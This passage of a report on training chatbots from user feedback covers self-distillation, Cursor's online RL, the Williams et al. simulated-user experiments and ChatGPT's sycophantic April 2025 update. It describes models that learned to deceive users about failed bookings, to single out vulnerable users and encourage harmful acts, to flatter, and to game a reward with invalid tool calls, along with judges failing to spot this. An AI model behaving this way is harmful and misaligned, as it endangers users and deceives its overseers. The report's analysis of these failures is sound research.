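Here $p(y_i)$ is the token's original probability from step 2, and $q(y_i)$ is its probability given the user's reply, from step 3. The signal is zero if the reply doesn't change the token's probability.

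In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented numbers, the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 and the comma after it 0.60. With the objection in its context, the model gives "YES" 0.90 and the comma 0.03. The signal is $\log(0.90/0.80)$, or about 0.12, for "YES" and $\log(0.03/0.60)$, or about −3.0, for the comma.

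Training therefore makes "YES" slightly more likely and any continuation after it much less likely. The signal for "water" would probably be weaker than the signal for the comma, because once the comma is there, even a model that has seen the objection is likely to add more words. A thumbs-down on the whole answer could not have separated the correct "YES" from the unwanted explanation.

The update has a simple mathematical justification. Training aims to bring the model's probabilities for the next token without the reply, $p$, closer to those with the reply, $q$, which stay fixed during the update. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that keeps a model near its starting point in RLHF. Its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest as the parameters $\theta$ change, is

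$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla_\theta p(v)=p(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)$, and $\log\big(p(v)/q(v)\big)$ is the learning signal with its sign reversed, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[A(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)\big]$$

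To reduce the distance, training moves in the opposite direction and changes each token's log-probability in proportion to its signal. In practice, the researchers use only the token that appears in the answer. If the model wrote the answer itself, this gives the same update on average as using every possible token.

Irrelevant replies have little effect in this method. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?", the signals for the email were close to zero. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. But the method doesn't distinguish personal preferences from general ones. If a developer trained a shared model on that exchange, the model might write more formal emails for other people too.

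Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward, which is how much the user values each answer. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as evidence about which answer came before it. Taken literally, this fails for complaints. A user is more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer than a short one, so the complaint would be evidence for the long answer. The method presumably works because the prompt presents the reply as guidance. Even if the assumptions held, the method would maximise the hidden reward of whoever was talking to the model, including someone who wanted a harmful answer.

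### Results from 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, which consists of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. It provided 14,000 conversations with follow-ups and about 50,000 sets of request, answer and reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in training rescored other models' answers instead of their own. The experiment therefore approximates the method described above.

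The table gives the scores of two Qwen3 models before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests answers to general requests, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. ArenaHard-v2 has one section of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, and another for creative writing.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
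|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to make use of users' replies. The changes on hard prompts may also be partly due to chance. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of such scores is roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points, although testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained at most 1.8 points on any test.

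The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat without selecting for feedback. It still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but lost 0.6 on hard prompts. Copying the logged answers doesn't explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when the researchers trained it only to imitate those answers.

In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned the preferences of a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. The same model played both the user and the judge. The researchers told the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers stayed accurate as their style changed.

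The benchmark scores also provide little evidence about harmful behaviour. A model can follow an instruction to use exactly three bullet points while giving dangerous advice, and InstructGPT became better at following instructions without reliably refusing harmful ones. Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. None of the tests measured flattery or encouragement of harm. If a user responds to a justified refusal with "Stop lecturing me and answer", the method could make the refusal less likely, just as it discouraged the unwanted words about water. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meaning replies from hostile ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time.

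### Why the results differ

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints worked better than training on new answers from a stronger model. Many of Liu and colleagues' results also look good when models are only compared before and after training. Mistral's WildBench score, for example, rose from −19.0 to 31.8 with training on complaints, but it rose to 56.2 with training on new answers to random requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues had no equivalent control. Training on the same conversations with the users' replies shuffled would help to show how much of their improvement came from what users wrote.

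The training methods also differ in how they handle messages that aren't feedback. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate a whole new answer even when the detector had mistaken an ordinary message for a complaint. In self-distillation, a reply unrelated to the answer produces almost no change. The Qwen3 models are also newer than Vicuna and Mistral and probably better at interpreting replies, which matters when a model acts as its own teacher.

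The studies had no benchmark in common. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not use WildBench, where training on complaints lowered scores most. Their closest equivalent is the hard-prompt section of ArenaHard. Qwen3-4B's score fell there, as did Qwen3-8B's after training on unselected conversations. These drops were small, but they leave open whether self-distillation avoids the problem Liu and colleagues found on difficult requests.

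### Coding assistants that retrain on users' reactions

Some coding products already retrain often on what users do. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The user accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

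$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The model Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same amount of use, since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01. The main benefit was that programmers saw far fewer unwanted suggestions.

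Jackson and colleagues report that in the A/B test of Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, response times fell by 10.3%, and users kept slightly more edits and sent slightly fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no margins of error. Cursor also runs offline evaluations before releasing a new version. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that one of these uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.

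Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from training, so Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in a live product, because users who are trying to get work done won't put up with them. But this applies only to faults that users notice. If a programmer accepts code with a hidden security flaw and leaves it in place, the reward may count it as a success.

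GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new custom model for Copilot, another coding assistant, led users to accept and keep 20% more characters and raised the acceptance rate by 12%. To train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub uses scores from a large reasoning model that follows written criteria. The company regularly examines the suggestions and updates the criteria. This takes more work than training directly on clicks, but it lets the company penalise faults that users overlook.

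A later version of Composer uses a method closely related to Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation, with a hint in place of the user's reply. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model calling a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, which makes the wrong call less likely, and trains the model to match those new probabilities without the reminder. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, but does not report its effect separately. Because Cursor decides what the hints ask for, a hostile user cannot directly control what the model learns, but Cursor can only write hints for faults it knows about.

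## An experiment with users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment on what a chatbot learns when some users give good ratings to answers that harm them. Other language models simulated the users, because testing real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

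The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their test conversations. After a few rounds of training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it encouraged drug use and lied about bookings.

### Learning from single ratings

The training method was a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Unlike InstructGPT's training, KTO learns from ratings of single answers and needs neither comparisons nor a reward model. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method has four steps:

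1. Keep a frozen copy of the model.
2. For each rated answer, divide its probability under the model in training by its probability under the frozen copy, and take the logarithm. Call the result $r$.
3. Estimate how far the model has moved from the copy overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the reference point, $z_0$.
4. Adjust the parameters to raise $r$ above $z_0$ if the answer got a thumbs-up, and to push it below $z_0$ if it got a thumbs-down.

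In its simplest form, training maximises the average of

$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $v$ levels off.

Williams and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Suppose training makes a popular answer 20 times as likely, so $r$ is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. If the model has otherwise changed little and $z_0$ is 0.5, $v$ rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the model has changed as much everywhere, $z_0$ is also 3.0 and $v$ stays at 0.50. The model therefore gains more by learning what made that answer popular than by changing all its answers.

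In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat a leading method that needs paired comparisons. Because $v$ levels off at both ends, KTO gives little weight to examples that are very hard to fit, which may help it ignore mistaken ratings. This probably doesn't protect against users who consistently reward the same harmful behaviour.

In each round, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment, and the simulated user scored the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten highest-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-scoring as thumbs-down, then trained the model on those 20. They repeated the process with the updated model until the scores stopped rising.

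### What the model learned

The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the therapy setting, the model received notes about a user and a message about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or violence. The simulated users wanted approval, and the model learned to encourage them and stop mentioning the consequences. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection.

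In the booking setting, users asked for flights, hotel rooms, restaurant tables or event tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users disliked errors and couldn't see the tool's messages, so the model got better ratings by hiding the failure. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded or asked for more details without mentioning the error. At other times it tried to discourage the user from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

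Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's answer. Users who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and nudge users towards acting.

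In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their views and preferred answers that matched those views. The original model already tended to agree with users. After training, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme positions.

Some of the behaviour carried over between settings. A model trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

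Many people with an addiction would value an honest warning more than approval. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the chatbot supported their harmful plans, while the others wanted it to discourage such plans. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

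Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because responding to everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one group or the other.

Selecting extreme ratings may have given the small group of gameable users more influence. A random batch of 160 conversations would include about three with these users. If those three received the highest scores, they would be three of the ten positive examples.

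The model also learned to target gullible users when the notes didn't label them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which appeared in details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users labelled gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful.

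In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. It therefore also gave harmful advice to some users who would not have rewarded it.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering. In one test, a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a small dose would help him stay awake at work. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. The written reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning is weak evidence of intent to manipulate, because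 a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer and because the researchers used extreme instructions to elicit it.

### Why ratings and standard tests missed the problem

Average ratings can rise while a small group gets worse advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of users always rate the chatbot 7 out of 10, while the other 2% raise their rating from 3 to 9 once it starts encouraging them. The average rises from 6.92 to 7.04, which looks like a small improvement. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of the affected users. Among a million users, 20,000 would be affected.

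Standard tests were no better at finding the problem. Williams and colleagues used a toxicity test and two sycophancy tests. One sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions, each given with and without a hint about what the user believes. In the other, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and the test measures whether the feedback becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A quiz question contains no sign that the user depends on the chatbot or wants permission to drink, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

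Checking conversations like those used in training worked better, but only when the harm was obvious. A language model acting as a judge could recognise harmful answers in the therapy and political settings, but often missed the subtler nudging in the booking and advice settings. Outsiders usually can't run this check because they don't have the training conversations.

Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. A developer would still need to break these results down by type of user, because an overall average could hide a small group that the model treats differently.

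### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first added ordinary safety training to each round, using public collections of safe and unsafe answers. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The models scored better on the standard tests but still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on those tests might have released the model with more confidence than before.

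The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first three versions of this filter used a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles and a five-point harm score. The fourth used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best, and combining their advantages did not always help.

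The filter backfired in the booking setting. It stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but they might never realise that the chatbot was hiding an error when it discouraged a trip. The judge missed much of this behaviour, even though it could see the tool's messages and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

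In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering left the reward for approval in place, so presumably the more encouraging of these conversations got the best ratings and each round moved the model a little further toward harmful behaviour.

### How realistic was the experiment?

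Real users might not behave like the simulated ones, but Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority would need to for the same problem to arise. People may reward harmful answers because they want validation, because the damage comes later, or because they can't see what the chatbot has done. Others may deliberately try to teach it bad behaviour. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human annotators' ratings led models to mislead the annotators about facts and code. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer.

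This reply makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs in real products. Every simulated conversation received a score, whereas real users rate few answers. The effect could be weaker if vulnerable people seldom give ratings, or stronger if they give more than others. Products also usually combine user ratings with other rewards. Real user feedback has distorted models, leading to the excessive goodbyes that Han and colleagues found and to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. However, neither case shows that a model learned to single out vulnerable users.

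Some of the settings were contrived. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and risky choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. In the booking setting, the chatbot was also told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the lack of realism, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They add that a model could learn to encourage only the users who would probably enjoy a risky choice at first. This is reasonable, but they tested small proportions of gameable users only in the therapy setting.

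The model was also small, so the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again increased significantly. They regard these results as a lower bound because they had tuned the training less carefully for these models.

### Larger models are not always safer

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later found that the effect of model size depends on the setting. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on modified versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half the examples came from gameable users. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

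In the therapy setting, larger models showed less of this targeting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and political settings they showed more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. When the researchers told the chatbot in the advice setting that it was a therapist, the link between size and greater harm disappeared. When they also added explicit descriptions of vulnerability and removed differences in writing style, larger models tended to be safer, as in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warning signs, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

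Eshuijs and colleagues used a different training method, which may explain why large models resisted becoming harmful in the therapy setting when Gemma 2 had not. Their method compares five answers to the same prompt, so a model can learn a harmful response only if it already produces one fairly often. Williams and colleagues' method picked the highest-scoring of 160 conversations, which gave rare harmful answers a better chance of entering the training data. Safety training also mattered, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots.

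Six of the seven safety benchmarks predicted poorly which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted the results well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting. Early behaviour was also a poor predictor. Three Qwen models treated both groups equally at the start, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than two smaller ones. The study also used simulated users, and its largest model was smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so it doesn't show how today's leading models would respond to the same training.

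### Training to win over an audience

Training a chatbot on approval can make it less honest even if it doesn't know who is vulnerable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the version that most of the simulated people preferred. A second method also trained it to predict their comments.

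The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
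| Sales, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". Populist rhetoric in election messages also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

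The paper's headline percentages make some of these changes sound larger than they were. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, a substantial increase from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. But the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from roughly 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou report it alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The sales figure is also a lead in percentage points over an even contest, not an increase in purchases.

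Real people did prefer the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports using simulated audiences to predict what people will like, but it doesn't show that people would reward a false claim they could check. The increase in dishonesty also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

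### Newer models with a hidden goal

The evidence from newer models comes from giving them instructions, not from training them on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. They secretly told each assistant to promote an option that it wouldn't normally recommend. Fourteen models followed the instruction, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to promote the option. One assistant told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund.

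OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. So capable models don't inevitably manipulate users, though a model that resists an instruction to manipulate might still learn to do it if rewarded. The other models could already use a customer's vulnerability to persuade them, so training on approval might only need to make this behaviour more frequent.

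The study also suggests why a general-purpose judge makes a weak filter. Jiang and colleagues gave language models replies that all promoted the hidden goal and asked them to identify those that exploited a customer's situation. Without special training, the models averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability not included in their training.

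## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update used a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". More worryingly, according to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

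OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

### How a thumbs reward can favour flattery

ChatGPT has several reward signals. OpenAI says the primary one, which it doesn't describe, had been limiting sycophancy. The April update added the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, used fresher data, and changed the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward's influence, and that the thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

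An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of $w$. The flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.6+0.9w>0.8+0.5w$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.5. Now suppose that another change in the same update makes the primary reward slightly more lenient, so that it gives the flattering answer 0.7. The table shows the totals.

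| Thumbs weight | Flattering answer's primary score | Candid total | Flattering total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

With a thumbs weight of 0.4 and no other change, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. It also scores higher if the primary reward becomes more lenient and there is no thumbs reward. When a developer makes both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

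Training magnifies small differences in reward, so even leads as narrow as these could greatly change the model's behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights, unlike Meta's researchers, who gave the weight of their heart reward.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct test of the explanation. The company later traced ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins to a reward signal as well.

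User ratings are probably not the only source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in several families of models at successive stages of training. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, often gave up correct answers in mathematics and medicine. In every family, the tendency to validate users rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Removing the thumbs reward would therefore probably make a model less flattering, but not candid.

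### Why the checks failed

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the new version generally did well on them. The company's safety evaluations tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Company researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

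In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of the update, known inside OpenAI as HH, to those of the few other candidates that reached this stage, and they were more likely to come back to it daily. However, the test was a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-ups, because thumbs ratings were among the results OpenAI looked at. If users rewarded flattery in training, they would presumably reward it in the test too.

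Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI states that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI's internal process for correcting the model also failed, because the people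 who had identified the fault couldn't stop the release.

### Ratings and complaints

OpenAI trained the model on users' thumbs ratings, which gave no reasons, and these ratings helped cause the fault. Users then helped expose it by describing the problem in complaints. OpenAI acted on the complaints and its own monitoring within two days of completing the release.

The most vocal users may not have been the ones who rated answers with the thumbs buttons. The same person could also do both, because praise is pleasant when it seems deserved, and a user rating one answer has little reason to doubt it. Public posts let users see strangers receiving the same praise for absurd ideas and realize that it meant nothing.

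OpenAI had also received an earlier warning in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails described a fault but didn't complain about it, so a system that counted only negative feedback would have treated the senders as satisfied customers. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

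### An incomplete rollback

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally, that was also sycophantic. After the failed update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place until a new default model arrived in August.

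*The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible, but they show why a milder fault could still matter. Users had noticed HH because its flattery was ridiculous. They were probably less likely to report a version whose praise was easier to believe.

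### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more ways for people to give feedback before a release, a choice of default personalities, and changes to training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI made more specific commitments. It would treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

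The promise to block releases addresses the decision that went wrong. The effect of the promise about long-term satisfaction depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it measures how often people return, a flattering model might still pass, because HH had increased daily returns in its A/B test. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

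### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more fundamental correction than changing the system prompt. The company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones, then used the score as a reward signal in training.

In an offline sycophancy evaluation where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. Independent tests are important because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and the model may partly have learned to score well with the company's grader.

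Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and through the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. The researchers ran 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and interface, and two research assistants graded every response. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions) per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

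The study is small and the graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. Its results point in the same direction as OpenAI's, so a real improvement is likely. The study also shows how quickly such results can go out of date. In August 2025, a test of GPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

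Part of the explanation may be a new version of the default model, launched on 3 October and covered in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on responses to distress, and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of its standards.

There is less sign of progress across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI scored a different fault in everyday conversations, and a model could flatter users less while still giving them one-sided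 advice.

Sycophancy can also return. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, a small increase but well beyond chance. The score then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which was no better than 2.0.

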